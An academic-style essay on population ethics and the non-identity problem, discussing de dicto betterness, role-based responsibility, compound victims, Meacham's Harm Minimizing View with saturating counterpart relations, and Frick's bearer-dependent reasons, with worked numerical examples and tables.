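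When the same person has the role either way, the two comparisons agree. Ruth is already pregnant, so her treatment is better for her child on both. The comparisons differ for Clare, who would have had a different child if she had chosen otherwise. The child who would have lived to eighty has no claim of his own here, but the life he would have had is the standard for judging how much better Clare could have done by her child.

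The de dicto comparison also requires someone to be Clare's child in both outcomes. If she stays childless, no one is her child, so this outcome is not worse de dicto for her child. This fits neutrality, and the comparison still implies that Clare should wait if she is going to have a child. A drawback is that it also gives her no reason to stay childless if her child's life would be bad. We then need a different reason not to create the child, such as the harm to the child herself.

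### Parents and officials

Answering Parfit's complaint about wordplay requires examples of people who rightly care whether an outcome is better de dicto, and prospective parents are good candidates.

Before she conceives, a woman may stop smoking, save money and move to a house near a good school for the sake of her child. She has no particular child in mind. She wants her child, whoever that turns out to be, to have a good start. The move will almost certainly change when she conceives, and so which child she has. Nobody thinks her preparations rest on a mistake, but they would if concern for a child always had to be concern for a particular one, since the child who grows up near the good school would not have existed if she had stayed put.

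Officials often have duties of this form too. For example, suppose the safety officer of a ferry company orders stronger railings. The work keeps the ferry in dock for a week and disrupts the timetable, so different passengers are on board when a storm comes. Three of them break an arm. If the officer had done nothing, thirty other passengers would have drowned, and these three would have been safe at home. So her order was worse de re for every passenger the storm hurt. She still did her job well, because her job was to protect whoever would be on board.

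This example supports the de dicto approach less than it seems to. The new railings saved thirty existing people from drowning, so someone who cares only about particular people can approve of the order by comparing thirty lives with three broken arms. In Clare's case there is no one like the thirty. The ferry example shows that it is natural to describe a duty by the role of the people it protects, but we can explain the officer's duty without de dicto betterness. The woman who moves house is better evidence, because no particular child gains from the move.

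### The people alive in 2150

Many people can fill the same role at once. If we replace ten billion people at level 80 with ten billion others at level 30, things are worse de dicto for the people alive in 2150, just as they are for Clare's child. This is true even though the two populations have no members in common, and we don't need to know who any of these people are.

This verdict is easy to reach because the groups are the same size and everyone within each group lives equally well. When a hundred billion people would live at level 30, the role has ten times as many occupants. The definition doesn't specify how to compare them with the original ten billion, because it is worded as if "whoever has the role" were always one person. We have to add a rule, and there are at least three possible ones.

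We could compare the average welfare of the two groups. This is probably what people have in mind when they ask whether pensioners are better off than they were a generation ago, since a rise in the number of pensioners would not make the answer yes. We could compare total welfare instead. Or we could treat "the people alive in 2150" as a set of positions and compare the occupants of each position in the two outcomes. We would then also have to decide how to treat a position that is occupied in only one outcome.

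| Rule for comparing "the people alive in 2150" with 10 billion at level 80 | 10 billion others at 30 | 100 billion others at 30 | 100 billion others at 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Total | Worse | Better | Better |
| Place by place, leaving out the extra places | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Place by place, counting an empty place as zero | Worse | Better | Better |

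The last rule is the total view in another form. When a hundred billion people would live at level 30, ten billion places lose 50 each, which is 500 billion, and ninety billion places gain 30 each, which is 2,700 billion. The net gain is 2,200 billion, the difference between the two totals. The rule also treats an empty place as if someone at level zero filled it. Applied to a single role, that would make it worse de dicto for Clare's child if she never had one, which would no longer fit with neutrality.

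The average rule condemns the swap for a hundred billion people at level 30, as many who object to the first swap will want. But it also condemns the swap for a hundred billion at level 79, and would do so for any number of people at that level. It also has trouble with mere additions. If ten billion people will live at level 80 in any case and we add ten billion more at level 60, the average falls to 70. The rule implies that this is worse for the people alive in 2150, although it is worse for no one de re and the added people have good lives.

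If we compare place by place and leave out the extra places, the verdict on this addition depends on which places we count as extra. If the newcomers take new places, no original place is held by someone worse off than its holder would be without the addition. If we put the newcomers in the original places and treat the people at level 80 as extra, every original place is held by someone worse off. Nothing in the phrase "the people alive in 2150" favors one arrangement over the other. For a family we might appeal to birth order, but the world's population has no such order.

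So the de dicto approach implies on its own that the first swap is wrong. For the other two, it needs a separate rule about numbers, because the idea of doing well by whoever will exist does not include one.

### Which roles matter

Almost any description picks out a role, such as the people alive in 2150, the people living on the coast that year, the poorest million people that year, or the person that year whose name comes last in the alphabet. One policy can be better de dicto for some of these and worse for others. If we let the sea rise and the coast becomes so dangerous that only the very rich stay there, in fortified towns, the people living on the coast may be better off de dicto than under a safer policy, but that is not a reason to let the sea rise.

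The best reply is that a role matters when someone has special responsibilities to whoever occupies it. Haramia (2014) takes this approach in *Roles and Responsibilities*. She keeps the everyday comparative account of harm, on which an act harms someone if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and looks for the harm in non-identity cases through the responsibilities that people take on with certain roles. She notes that such harm is often permissible. An employer who hires another candidate leaves you worse off but may have done nothing wrong. So a de dicto harm is not automatically a wrong either, and we have to ask what the agent was responsible for.

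This removes gerrymandered roles such as "the person whose name comes last in the alphabet", because nobody is responsible for whoever fills them, whereas a parent is responsible for her child. It also explains how a duty can exist before the person it protects. For example, a couple who agree to foster the next child who needs a home have duties to that child before anyone knows who it will be.

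The reply works less well for generations. Haramia separates choices about one's own children from social choices, where we have to consider our roles as members of society or as stewards for those who come after us. Perhaps we are stewards of everyone alive in 2150 only because our acts affect how well they will live. In that case we are stewards of anyone whose life depends on us, including people living on the coast and people with names beginning with Z, so appealing to responsibility no longer narrows the list of roles. Perhaps stewardship instead depends on something more particular, such as passing on a country's institutions. Then a government may have a steward's duty to its own country's future citizens, but it is not clear that anyone has one to the population of the world. Haramia does not claim to offer a principle that marks exactly when an act of creation is wrong, but we would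 need one for populations.

A further problem arises even when an agent is clearly responsible for whoever has a certain role. A headteacher could improve her pupils' exam results by admitting only the strongest applicants. That would be better de dicto for her pupils, but she would have taught nobody anything more. A mother who secretly exchanged her sick newborn for a healthy one would have a healthier child, but what she did would be monstrous. Both women improve matters only by changing who has the role, as Clare does if she waits.

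A defender can say that the mother's case is different because her baby already exists. Once a particular child is hers, her duties are to that child, and they forbid her to exchange him for anyone. Before conception there is no particular child, so she can only be concerned for whoever will be her child. This seems right, and it also explains why Clare can love her son and be glad he exists while admitting that she should have waited.

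It doesn't deal with the headteacher, who has not yet admitted anyone. The problem in her case is that the school contributes no more to its pupils, although they are more able. We could therefore judge how well someone treats the people who fill a role by what she gives them, not by how well off they are. But then Clare's duty to wait depends on her giving more to a child who will live to eighty than to one who will live to forty, and what she gives is life itself. The de dicto approach would then need existential benefits, which it was supposed to do without.

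Someone may still ask why we should care about the role and not the person in it. Clare's son cannot truthfully complain that she could have treated him better. The ferry officer owed it to her employer to look after the passengers, so neglecting them would have wronged her employer, whoever was on board, but no employer gave Clare her task. If she wrongs nobody by conceiving now, the defender must say that we can fail in a responsibility without failing anyone in particular. Parfit would have agreed that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone, but this is not what people usually hope for from a theory based on what is good for people. Hare later looked for a firmer basis in benevolence towards particular people, in *The Limits of Kindness* (2013).

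### A victim made of two people

Johansson tries to find an actual victim. His example is Wilma, whose choice is like Clare's. She can have Will now, whose disease leaves him with a life barely worth living, or take pills for two months and have Liam, who would be much happier. She has Will. Johansson borrows from Boonin an argument that she has done nothing wrong:

1. Wilma's act does not make anyone worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
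2. If so, it does not harm anyone.
3. If it does not harm anyone, it does not wrong anyone.
4. If it does not wrong anyone, it is permissible.

Some philosophers reject the second step and say that Wilma harms Will. Molly Gardner defends this view by asking how well off Will would have been if he had existed without his poor health, even though Wilma could not have brought that about. Johansson replies with the case of a surgeon who gives a blind man normal sight. The surgeon's assistant always does some extra work on the patient's eyes, which sometimes, by pure chance, improves the result further. In one version of the case, if the man had existed without normal sight, he would most likely have had even better sight. Gardner's account then implies that the surgeon harmed him. Johansson concludes that depriving someone of a good doesn't count against an act if the agent had no way of giving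 him that good.

He also notes that Wilma would have been permitted to have Will if her only alternative had been to have no child. In the actual case she could have had Liam instead, but she does the same thing to Will in both cases, so that can hardly be the main thing wrong with her choice.

If Wilma never conceives Liam, it seems that she cannot have harmed him, because nobody can stand in a relation, such as being harmed by someone, without existing. One could answer with a theory that the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, on which everything that could exist does exist. On this theory, Liam exists even if he is never conceived, but he is not a person and has no body. Yet he would then have no capacity for pleasure or pain, so it is hard to see how he could have any level of welfare, even zero, for Wilma to have lowered.

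Johansson's own suggestion is that the victim is William, an object made up of Will and Liam, as an ordinary person is made up of an upper half and a lower half. Since Will is part of William, William has Will's brain, and so it seems that he must also have Will's experiences and level of welfare. If Wilma had waited, William would have had Liam's brain and Liam's much higher welfare. So Wilma has made William worse off than he would otherwise have been. This is harm de re, to a particular individual, and the first step of Boonin's argument is false.

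Readers may find it incredible that William exists, and Johansson doesn't believe it either. He rejects the theory that merely possible people exist, and claims only that the proposal deserves more attention than it has had. One obvious objection is that William would have led a completely different life if Wilma had waited. Johansson replies that we can wrong an ordinary person by giving him a bad life when we could have given him a much better and completely different one. Another is that there would be countless other compounds, such as one made of all Wilma's possible children, and that Wilma harms many of them too. Johansson compares this with the theory that people have temporal parts, which many metaphysicians accept. On that theory, if you suffer at noon, so do you-today and you-this-year.

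The most important objection for population ethics concerns adding people. An existing person who isn't very happy and a merely possible person who would be very happy also form a compound. If we created the possible person, the compound would contain two minds, one of them very happy, and it would plausibly be better off. So we seem to harm the compound by not creating him. Johansson admits that appealing to harm then loses one of its main advantages, which is that it spares us a duty to create happy people. He thinks such a duty is easier to accept when there is a living individual who is worse off without the new person.

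For whole populations, having a compound as the victim is not much help, because replacing one population with another harms some compounds and benefits others. Suppose, as Johansson's remarks about adding people suggest, that a compound's welfare is the sum of the welfare of the people in it. If we replace ten billion people at level 80 with ten billion others at level 30, a compound of one person from each population falls from 80 to 30, but a compound of one original person and three replacements rises from 80 to 90. To decide which compound matters, we would need something like the list of privileged roles that the de dicto approach lacked.

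With a hundred billion replacements at level 30, we can divide all possible people into ten billion compounds, each containing one original person and ten replacements. Each compound rises from 80 to 300, so on this division the swap harms nobody. The compound of everyone in both populations rises from 800 billion to 3,000 billion, the figures that the total view compares.

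## Minimizing harm by pairing people across possible futures

We can compare two possible populations person by person, even if they have no members in common, once we decide who in one corresponds to whom in the other. The trouble with places and compounds was that we could pair people in many ways, and the verdict depended on which we chose. Christopher Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012), proposes a rule for choosing a pairing and combines it with a principle that we ought to do as little harm as possible. Together, he claims, they meet Parfit's 1984 requirements for a new theory: solving the non-identity problem and the Mere-Addition Paradox, and avoiding the Repugnant and Absurd Conclusions.

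### Harm as a shortfall from the peak

Meacham measures harm by how far a person falls short of the best she could have had. His Harm Minimizing View works in four steps:

1. For each person, find the highest welfare she has in any outcome the agent could bring about. This is her peak. For this purpose, count her as having zero in outcomes where she does not exist.
2. The harm to a person in an outcome is the amount by which her welfare there falls below her peak.
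3. The harm an option does is the sum of the harms to everyone who exists in its outcome. People who do not exist in that outcome add nothing.
4. An option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm.

In an example Meacham calls Weighing Losses, the same two people, *a* and *b*, will exist whatever we do. Either both will live at level 10, or *a* will live at 15 and *b* at 0. Their peaks are 15 and 10. In the equal outcome *a* is 5 below her peak and *b* is at hers, so the harm is 5. In the unequal outcome *a* is at her peak and *b* is 10 below hers, so the harm is 10, and we ought to choose the equal outcome. The total view gives the same answer, since total welfare is 20 in the equal outcome and 15 in the unequal one. This always happens when the same people exist in every outcome, because the sum of their peaks is then fixed, and the harm in an outcome is that sum minus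 the total welfare.

Meacham's view and the total view can give different verdicts when our choice affects who exists. Suppose we can create nobody, or create one person at level 5 and another at −5, whose life is not worth living. On Meacham's view, creating nobody does no harm. If we create the pair, the happy person is at her peak of 5, but the unhappy person is 5 below her peak, which is the zero we assign her if she does not exist. Creating the pair therefore does 5 units of harm, and we ought to create nobody. On the total view, the options are equally good. On Meacham's view, the happy life could not make up for the bad one however good it was, because someone at her peak counts as zero in the sum of harms. The view therefore implies that we have a reason not to create people with bad lives but no reason to create people with good ones.

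One objection to the rule about zero is that never existing cannot be better or worse for anyone. Meacham thinks other philosophers have answered this. The rule has a limited role in any case, because it makes no difference to anyone with a good life, whose peak is already above zero, and it never implies that we harm someone by not creating her.

### Which child is the girl's child?

Meacham tests the view on Parfit's case of a fourteen-year-old girl who can have a child now or wait until she is twenty-one. He sets the girl's well-being level at 10 either way, and her child's at 5 if she has one now and 10 if she waits. If the child were the same person in both cases, having him now would leave him 5 below his peak, so she ought to wait.

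But the children would be different people. If each exists in only one outcome, each is as well off there as he could be, so neither option does any harm and the view permits the girl to choose either. By the same reasoning, it permits us to replace ten billion people at level 80 with ten billion others at level 30.

Meacham gets around this by drawing on counterpart theory, the philosopher David Lewis's account of what it means to say that something could have happened to a particular person. According to Lewis, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible world contains a plumber who is Bob's counterpart, meaning someone who resembles him in the relevant respects. The relation need not hold in both directions. You may resemble Bob more than anyone else in your world does, while someone else in Bob's world resembles you more than Bob does.

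The conversation determines which respects are relevant. Lewis wrote in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that "what you say makes itself true, if at all possible", because saying it creates a context that selects a suitable counterpart relation. If a friend tells the girl that her child would have a better start if she waited, the later child counts as a counterpart of the earlier one. If a philosopher then insists that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm, he is also right, and the children no longer count as counterparts. Lewis saw no conflict between these claims. But if harm depends on who has which counterpart, the girl would do wrong according to the friend but not the philosopher.

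Meacham thinks there should be a definite answer about what the girl may do, so he rejects pairings that shift with context. He leaves open how to understand the stable pairing that replaces them. We could say that moral discussion always selects the same counterpart relation. Then, when we discuss the ethics of the case, it is true that this child would have been better off. Or we could keep Lewis's theory unchanged and use a separate relation, which Meacham writes as "counterpart\*", only for working out harms. He concedes that someone might call the second version merely "person-affecting-ish".

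A pairing should also fit our intuitive judgements about who is who, and it should give plausible verdicts when combined with the correct moral theory. This may be circular, since we are also trying to find out which moral theory is correct. Meacham responds that we should assess the moral theory and the pairing method together.

### Pairing as many people as possible

Suppose an agent makes a choice at time *t*. For each outcome, Meacham maps the people in it to people in each of the other outcomes. The mapping must meet four conditions:

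1. *One-to-one function.* It maps nobody to more than one person, and it never maps two people to the same person.
2. *Before-t match.* It maps anyone who exists before *t* to someone in the other outcome who also exists before *t* and who is exactly like her in every respect that depends on how the world has gone up to then.
3. *Saturation.* It maps as many people as possible.
4. *Minimization.* No other mapping that meets the conditions above would give the outcome we are mapping from a lower harm.

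Meacham calls this kind of mapping a saturating counterpart relation. The girl already exists when she chooses, so the second condition pairs her with herself. Saturation then pairs the two children, since each outcome has only one new person. Having a child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so she ought to wait.

Minimization matters when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Suppose either one person will exist at level 10, or two people will exist, one at 10 and one at 5. Only one of the two can have a counterpart in the smaller outcome. Pairing the person at 5 with that counterpart would put her 5 below her peak, while pairing the person at 10 puts nobody below their peak. Minimizing harm therefore requires the second pairing, on which neither option does any harm and both are permissible. The rule also solves the problem that adding people caused for the place-by-place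 comparison. If ten billion people will live at level 80 in any case, and we add ten billion at level 60, the newcomers count as the extra people, so adding them does no harm.

Several mappings may meet all four conditions, but they give the same verdicts. Meacham does not claim that his conditions are the best possible. He allows that we might add further conditions to match our judgements about identity more closely, but he expects this would rarely change what we ought to do.

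This package gives a stronger verdict on the Repugnant Conclusion than the harm principle does alone. Suppose we can create ten people at level 100 or any number of different people at level 1. Under ordinary identity, nobody is below her peak in either outcome, so we may create the huge population but don't have to. Most people think we may not create it. Once we pair people, ten members of the huge population are each 99 below their peaks. Creating it does 990 units of harm, however many others it contains, while creating the ten people does none.

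The Absurd Conclusion is that it can matter morally whether people with the same levels of welfare live at the same time or one after another. Meacham's rule pairs each person in one future with someone at the same level in the other, so neither arrangement does any harm.

### Mere addition

Parfit's Mere-Addition Paradox involves three outcomes. In Meacham's version, Small contains ten people at welfare level 10, Uneven contains ten at level 10 and ten more at level 5, and Equal contains twenty at level 9. Three intuitive judgements about these outcomes form a circle. Uneven seems no worse than Small, since it only adds people with good lives. Equal seems better than Uneven, since its people are better off on average and all equally well off. Small seems at least as good as Equal, because otherwise we could repeat the process until we reached the Repugnant Conclusion.

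Meacham calculates the harm of each option as follows:

| Options available | Harm in Small | Harm in Uneven | Harm in Equal | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Uneven | 0 | 0 | not available | Both |
| Uneven and Equal | not available | 40 | 10 | Equal |
| Small and Equal | 0 | not available | 10 | Small |
| All three | 0 | 40 | 10 | Small |

The view agrees with the intuitive judgement about each pair and gives a definite answer when all three outcomes are available. To do this, it must violate a common principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Meacham's version, two options that are both permissible in one choice must be either both permissible or both impermissible in any other choice that includes them. Similarly, if an option is ruled out in favor of another in one choice, it must be ruled out whenever both are available. On this view, however, Small and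 Uneven are both permissible when they are the only options, but only Small is permissible when Equal is also available.

Meacham argues that this is a strength, because no theory that satisfies independence can respect all three judgements. If independence held, then in the choice between all three we could choose Small only if we could also choose Uneven. But Equal rules out Uneven, so Small would be ruled out too. Small also rules out Equal, so we would have no permissible option. This is a good argument against anyone who shares all three judgements and thinks we can always act permissibly. It does not show that every violation of independence is harmless.

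### The three test cases

The figures below apply Meacham's view to a case he did not discuss, the replacement of ten billion people at level 80. Present people are equally well off whatever we do, so they do not affect the result. Saturation pairs each of the ten billion future people with one of their replacements.

| People who exist instead of 10 billion at level 80 | Replacements with a counterpart | Shortfall of each | Harm if we swap | Harm if we do not |
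|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion at level 30 | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion | 0 |
| 100 billion at level 30 | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion | 0 |
| 100 billion at level 79 | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion | 0 |

The total harm is the same whichever ten billion replacements we pair, because everyone within a population lives equally well. In the two larger populations, the other ninety billion people have no counterparts. Their peaks are the levels at which they actually live, so they suffer no harm. If we do not make the swap, everyone is at level 80, and no counterpart is better off.

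So the view forbids all three swaps. Those who thought that extra people could not make up for worse lives will welcome its verdict on the hundred billion people at level 30. Unlike Parfit's Dual Principle, the view does not require us to decide how to weigh benefits to each against benefits to all.

The verdict on the hundred billion people at level 79 is much harder to accept, because so many more people would live almost as well. On this view, the swap does fifty times less harm than the others, but it is still forbidden, since an option is permissible only if no other does less harm. Creating a trillion people at level 79 would be forbidden too, because it would do exactly the same 10 billion units of harm.

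In an extreme case, suppose that we can have either ten billion future people at level 80 or just one at level 81. The single person would be as well off as she could be, whereas her counterpart among the ten billion would fall short by 1. The view therefore requires us to have the single person instead of the ten billion. The same reasoning requires us to replace a population whenever everyone in the new one would be better off, whether the newcomers are humans or AI minds with better lives than ours.

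Because Meacham applies Minimization separately to each outcome, the view can also give no weight to people who would be much better off. Suppose we can create two people at level 10, or three others, one at level 20 and two at level 9. To find the harm in the smaller outcome, we pair both of its members with the people at level 9, so neither is worse off than their counterpart and the harm is zero. To find the harm in the larger one, we must pair two of its three members with the people at level 10. At least one of those two is at level 9, so the harm is at least 1. On this view, we ought to create the two people at level 10, although the alternative contains someone who lives twice as well and two others who live nearly as well. The person at level 20 could have been a counterpart of someone in the smaller outcome, but the pairing that minimizes harm in that outcome leaves them out.

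### Whether the pairing finds a victim

Someone could object that these pairings have no moral significance. If we go ahead with the first swap, each replacement has a counterpart at level 80, but that counterpart is a different person, probably with different parents and in a different place. It is hard to see why the replacement should have any complaint just because her counterpart would have lived well. The rule pairs her with one of ten billion people, and it could have paired her with any of the others.

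Meacham suggests that we pair people up instinctively. Most of us react to the girl's decision by thinking it will be worse for her child, and he takes this to be a typical person-affecting judgement. He supposes that we do the same with strangers when we consider the Repugnant Conclusion, even after being told that the two populations share no members. This might explain why we find certain choices wrong, but it does not justify the reaction, and treating different people as one could just as well be the mistake that Parfit exposed. Meacham says that little depends on the explanation, because his view gives the right results either way. People who find some of those results wrong will want a reason for the pairing itself.

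There is a better reason for same number cases. *Infinite utility* (2021) pairs each person in one future with a counterpart born at the same moment in the other. The idea comes from Parfit's No Difference View. If it makes no moral difference that a policy changes who is born, we may rank policies as if the same people were born under both. The pairing then follows from a moral claim that many people already accept about the two medical programs.

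This reason supports pairing ten billion people with ten billion others if they would be born at the same times, but it doesn't support Saturation in general. When a hundred billion people might replace ten billion, we aren't choosing between outcomes for the same people, even if we set aside how our acts affect who is born. We then can't match every member of both populations by birth time, and we have no obvious reason to pair as many people as possible instead of comparing the groups in some other way.

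### When the view requires us to create nobody

The most serious problem arises when we could also create nobody. Suppose we can create three people at levels 1, 2 and 3, three people at level 2, or no one. If we create the unequal group, the person at level 1 has a counterpart at level 2, so the harm is 1. If we create the equal group, one of its members has a counterpart at level 3, so the harm is again 1. Creating nobody does no harm, so the view requires it, even though everyone in either group would have a life worth living.

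This case comes from an exchange between Meacham and two critics. Michelle Hutchinson pointed out that we can often choose between a more equal future and a less equal one, and that if we could also prevent future people from existing, Meacham's view might forbid both futures. Arden Koehler, who wrote a summary of his paper, added that pairing people seemed to make this problem worse for Meacham than for other person-affecting views. Meacham gave the example above and agreed that it might be worrying, but he doubted that counterparts caused the problem. If the same three people would exist in both groups, the harm principle would give the same verdict without pairing any strangers.

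Koehler conceded this, but had been thinking of a view that does not match people who don't yet exist. Meacham replied that this view also has a problem, since it lets us create a child whose life is barely worth living when we could have given the same child a great life without making anyone else worse off. Koehler found this hard to accept in general, but easy to accept from a person-affecting standpoint.

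The problem can arise without counterparts, as Meacham says, but the pairing makes it much more common. Under ordinary identity, it arises only when the same people could exist in more than one outcome, and two possible futures a few centuries away have almost nobody in common. Saturation pairs as many people as possible across any two futures, and some people will usually have counterparts who are better off. If present people are unaffected, creating nobody does no harm, so we may create a population only if doing so also does no harm.

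The ten billion people at level 80 pass this test in all three cases, because none of the alternatives contains anyone above level 80. But if we could also have ten billion people, half at level 81 and half at 79, then five billion people would be 1 below their peaks whichever population we chose. The view would then require us to have no future people, if we could do so without affecting anyone now alive.

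Meacham had discussed a smaller case of this kind in 2012, called Asymmetric Creation. We can create nobody, create two people at levels 5 and 10, or create two at levels 6 and 9. Creating either pair does 1 unit of harm, so we must create nobody. Meacham thinks we resist this conclusion because we unknowingly assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives. We could permissibly create either pair if the only other option were to create nobody, and we infer that we may still do so when both pairs are possible. He compares this case with Dominant Creation, in which the pairs live at 5 and 10 or at 10 and 20. There, too, we could permissibly create the worse-off pair if it were the only possible pair, but clearly not when we could create the better-off pair instead.

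The comparison doesn't support his verdict. Dominant Creation shows that a new option can make it wrong to create happy people, but in that case the new option is better for both of them. In Asymmetric Creation, each pair has one better-off and one worse-off member, and the pairs' totals are the same. Someone can agree that we must not create the worse-off pair in Dominant Creation and still deny that a choice between two roughly equal pairs could make it wrong to create either.

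Koehler suggested that Meacham could reply that we never really face three such options, because we decide whether to do one thing and then whether to do another. This would remove the counterexample, but as Koehler noted, it would also undermine Meacham's solution to the Mere-Addition Paradox, which relies on what we may do when three outcomes are available.

Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, call the general difficulty the Problem of Improvable Life Avoidance. A good life is improvable if the person could have had a better one, and theories that require us to minimize total harm imply that we should avoid creating such lives. Campbell and Kaczmarek say that these theories face an especially troubling form of the problem. Thornley (2023), in *The procreation asymmetry, improvable-life avoidance and impairable-life acceptance*, argues that more recent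 theories based on the complaints people could make face an acute version of it. In a newer version of their paper, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) also object that harm-avoidance theories can require options that are worse for someone and better for nobody.

The Harm Minimizing View does this in simple cases. Suppose Ann has three options. She can stay childless and live at level 5, have a child at level 5 and live at level 6 herself, or have the child and make sacrifices that leave her at level 2 and the child at level 10. Staying childless leaves Ann 1 below her peak. Having the child without making the sacrifices leaves the child 5 below its peak, and making them leaves Ann 4 below hers. The view therefore requires Ann to stay childless, even though she would be worse off than if she had the child at level 5, and nobody would be better off, since the child would never exist.

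The prospect of bad lives strengthens the case against creating people. Critics of the asymmetry, including Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug, argue that it implies we must let humanity die out, because some future people will inevitably have lives not worth living and the happy ones cannot outweigh them. Meacham replies that our reactions to extinction also reflect other concerns, such as the wishes of people now alive and the value of the species. He adds that we have no reason to think that having children generally leads to more harm than not having them. This last claim is more plausible for one couple's decision than for a choice that would leave no future people, because there would then be no future people to harm.

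In the later exchange, Meacham described a case meant to remove these distractions. We must create either seven billion people at level −10, or about eleven trillion people, of whom ten trillion live at level 50, six billion at 10 and just over a trillion at −1. All of them would live on another planet in machines that generate their experiences, and life on Earth would be unaffected. On his conditions, creating the smaller population does 63 billion units of harm and creating the larger one does 994 billion, so we must create the seven billion miserable people. Meacham said that his ordinary intuition probably favored the larger population, but not strongly, and that the opposite verdict didn't strike him as that bad. Anyone who thinks ten trillion excellent lives count for something will disagree. Meacham takes no firm position on which theory is right. He is sometimes drawn to this view,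 sometimes to a more traditional person-affecting one and sometimes to the total view.

### Denying that origins are essential

Meacham accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the girl's two possible children could be different people, and then pairs them for moral purposes. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta instead tries to solve the non-identity problem by denying that a person's origins are essential to her in the way the problem assumes.

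The argument that Clare's decision is not worse for her child depends on the claim that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. Many philosophers accept this claim because of Saul Kripke's work on essence. If we reject it, the argument fails, and we can no longer assume that her choice is worse for no one.

Even if a person could have had different origins, it does not follow that Clare's child would have been the healthy child if she had waited, so we still need something more to show that her choice is worse for him. We might add that there is no fact about whether he would have been that child beyond how we describe the case, and that "her child would have lived longer" is as good a description as any. But this brings back the flexibility that worried Meacham. A defender of Clare could choose another description on which the child would never have existed, and we would need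 a reason to prefer ours.

The metaphysical commitments of each solution depend partly on how we read Meacham. If his saturating relation is always the one that applies in moral discussion, then it is true in that discussion that Clare's son would have been healthier had she waited. This is close to denying that the son's origins are essential to him. If we use the counterpart\* relation instead, we can agree with Parfit that the two children are different people and that neither could have been the other. This avoids the dispute about essence, but we need a moral reason to count one child's life as a standard for another's. Meacham notes that people who reject counterpart theory could still use his conditions as a procedure for finding out what to do, though they would have less reason to adopt it.

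In Clare's case, an anti-essentialist solution only requires us to suppose that a child could have come from another egg and sperm of the same parents. For whole populations, it requires much more. After three centuries, the people in the two futures may have different parents, grandparents and countries, and we would have to suppose that a person in one future could still have been a person in the other. Saturation can pair any two future people, however different they are. This makes it easy to apply, but it departs greatly from Lewis's idea that a counterpart is someone similar.

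Denying that origins are essential also doesn't determine which ten billion people in a population of a hundred billion should have counterparts, or whether the rest should count for nothing. Nor does it by itself avoid the conclusion that we must create nobody. Suppose the three people at levels 1, 2 and 3 could each have lived at level 2. If we add up shortfalls as Meacham does, creating either group still does 1 unit of harm. To permit creating either group, we would have to change the principle about harm.

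## Reasons to choose better-off people without reasons to create people

Meacham's view can require us to create nobody because it counts every shortfall against an option but never counts a good life in the option's favor. Two other theories also include neutrality, but on these theories a person's welfare gives us a different kind of reason. Both are meant to show that if we are going to create people, we should create the better-off ones.

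### Reasons that depend on someone's existing

In his doctoral thesis, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014; central theory published as an article in 2020), Frick argues that most defenders of neutrality have asked *whose* welfare matters when they should have asked *how* it matters. They tried to limit the welfare that counts, for example to that of people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Such limits leave out both of Clare's possible children, so they can't explain why she should wait. Total utilitarians treat welfare as something to promote, so that making an existing person happier and creating a new happy person are two ways of doing the same thing. Frick thinks other values clearly don't work this way. We have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but no reason to create more people so that they can treat one another justly too.

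Promises are his main analogy. You have a reason not to make a promise that you can't keep, but no reason to make one just because you could keep it. Your reasons to keep promises depend on there being someone to whom you have promised something. Frick calls such reasons bearer-dependent, and argues that our reasons to benefit people are of this kind:

1. It matters that people have well-being only because people matter.
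2. A person matters because of her moral status, which depends on properties she has, such as being able to choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties, and so no moral status.
4. So if we don't create a happy person, it is of no moral concern that she isn't happy.
5. If her happiness had given us a moral reason to create her, our failure to do so would be of moral concern. So it gave us no such reason.

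Total utilitarians will reject the first step. Parfit could accept it and reject the last, since he thought we can have a reason to give someone a good life even if not doing so deprives nobody. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Frick of equivocating between two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern people. This complaint seems fair, because whether we value welfare for people's sake is a separate question from whether we have reason to bring people into existence. Aaron (2022) also denies that neutrality follows from the idea that we benefit people for their own sake, and argues that the proposed analogies fail.

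Frick then has to explain why we shouldn't create miserable people, who also don't exist when we decide. He appeals to what he calls normative standards, which apply to an outcome only if something in it makes them apply. If you climb Mount Everest, you will need a working oxygen mask. Not having one is a reason to stay at home, but having one is not a reason to climb. Similarly, if we create someone, the standard of her well-being applies, and we fail it if her life is not worth living.

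He expresses this as a conditional reason, the Threshold Requirement: we have a moral reason to ensure that, if we create a person, her life is at least worth living. We can comply by giving her such a life or by creating nobody. If her life would be miserable whatever we did, we can comply only by not creating her, so we have a reason not to. But if her life would be good, we still comply fully by creating nobody, so we have no reason to create her.

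The logic of conditional reasons does not by itself favor neutrality. A total utilitarian could propose a reason of the same form, to ensure that if we don't create a possible person, her life would not have been good. When her life would have been good whatever we did, the same rule of inference gives us a reason to create her. Frick therefore has to justify his choice of conditional by his argument about why people matter. He accepts something close to this, since he says that appealing to standards without that argument would beg the question. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) examine this combination of a conditional reason with rules of inference. They give it only qualified support, judging it more plausible than earlier accounts.

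### Does the Selection Requirement follow?

The Threshold Requirement doesn't require Clare to wait, because both of her possible children would have lives worth living. Frick adds a Maximization Requirement, on which we have a reason to give a person we create a better life instead of a worse one. This explains why Ruth should take the treatment, but it covers only choices between better and worse lives for the same person, so it doesn't require Clare to wait either.

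Frick introduces the Selection Requirement for her case. Suppose we can create either of two people, both with lives worth living, and one would be better off. If we are to create anyone, we have a reason to create the better-off person instead of the other. This reason is contrastive, meaning it favors one option over another without favoring it over every alternative. It doesn't favor creating the better-off person over creating nobody, so it is compatible with neutrality.

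Frick derives this requirement from a more general principle. If different standards of the same kind would apply in two outcomes, and all else is equal, we have a reason to choose the outcome in which the relevant standard is better satisfied. For example, suppose you can either make one person a promise that you will keep only in part, though well enough, or make someone else a similar promise that you will keep perfectly. Frick believes you have a reason to make the second promise.

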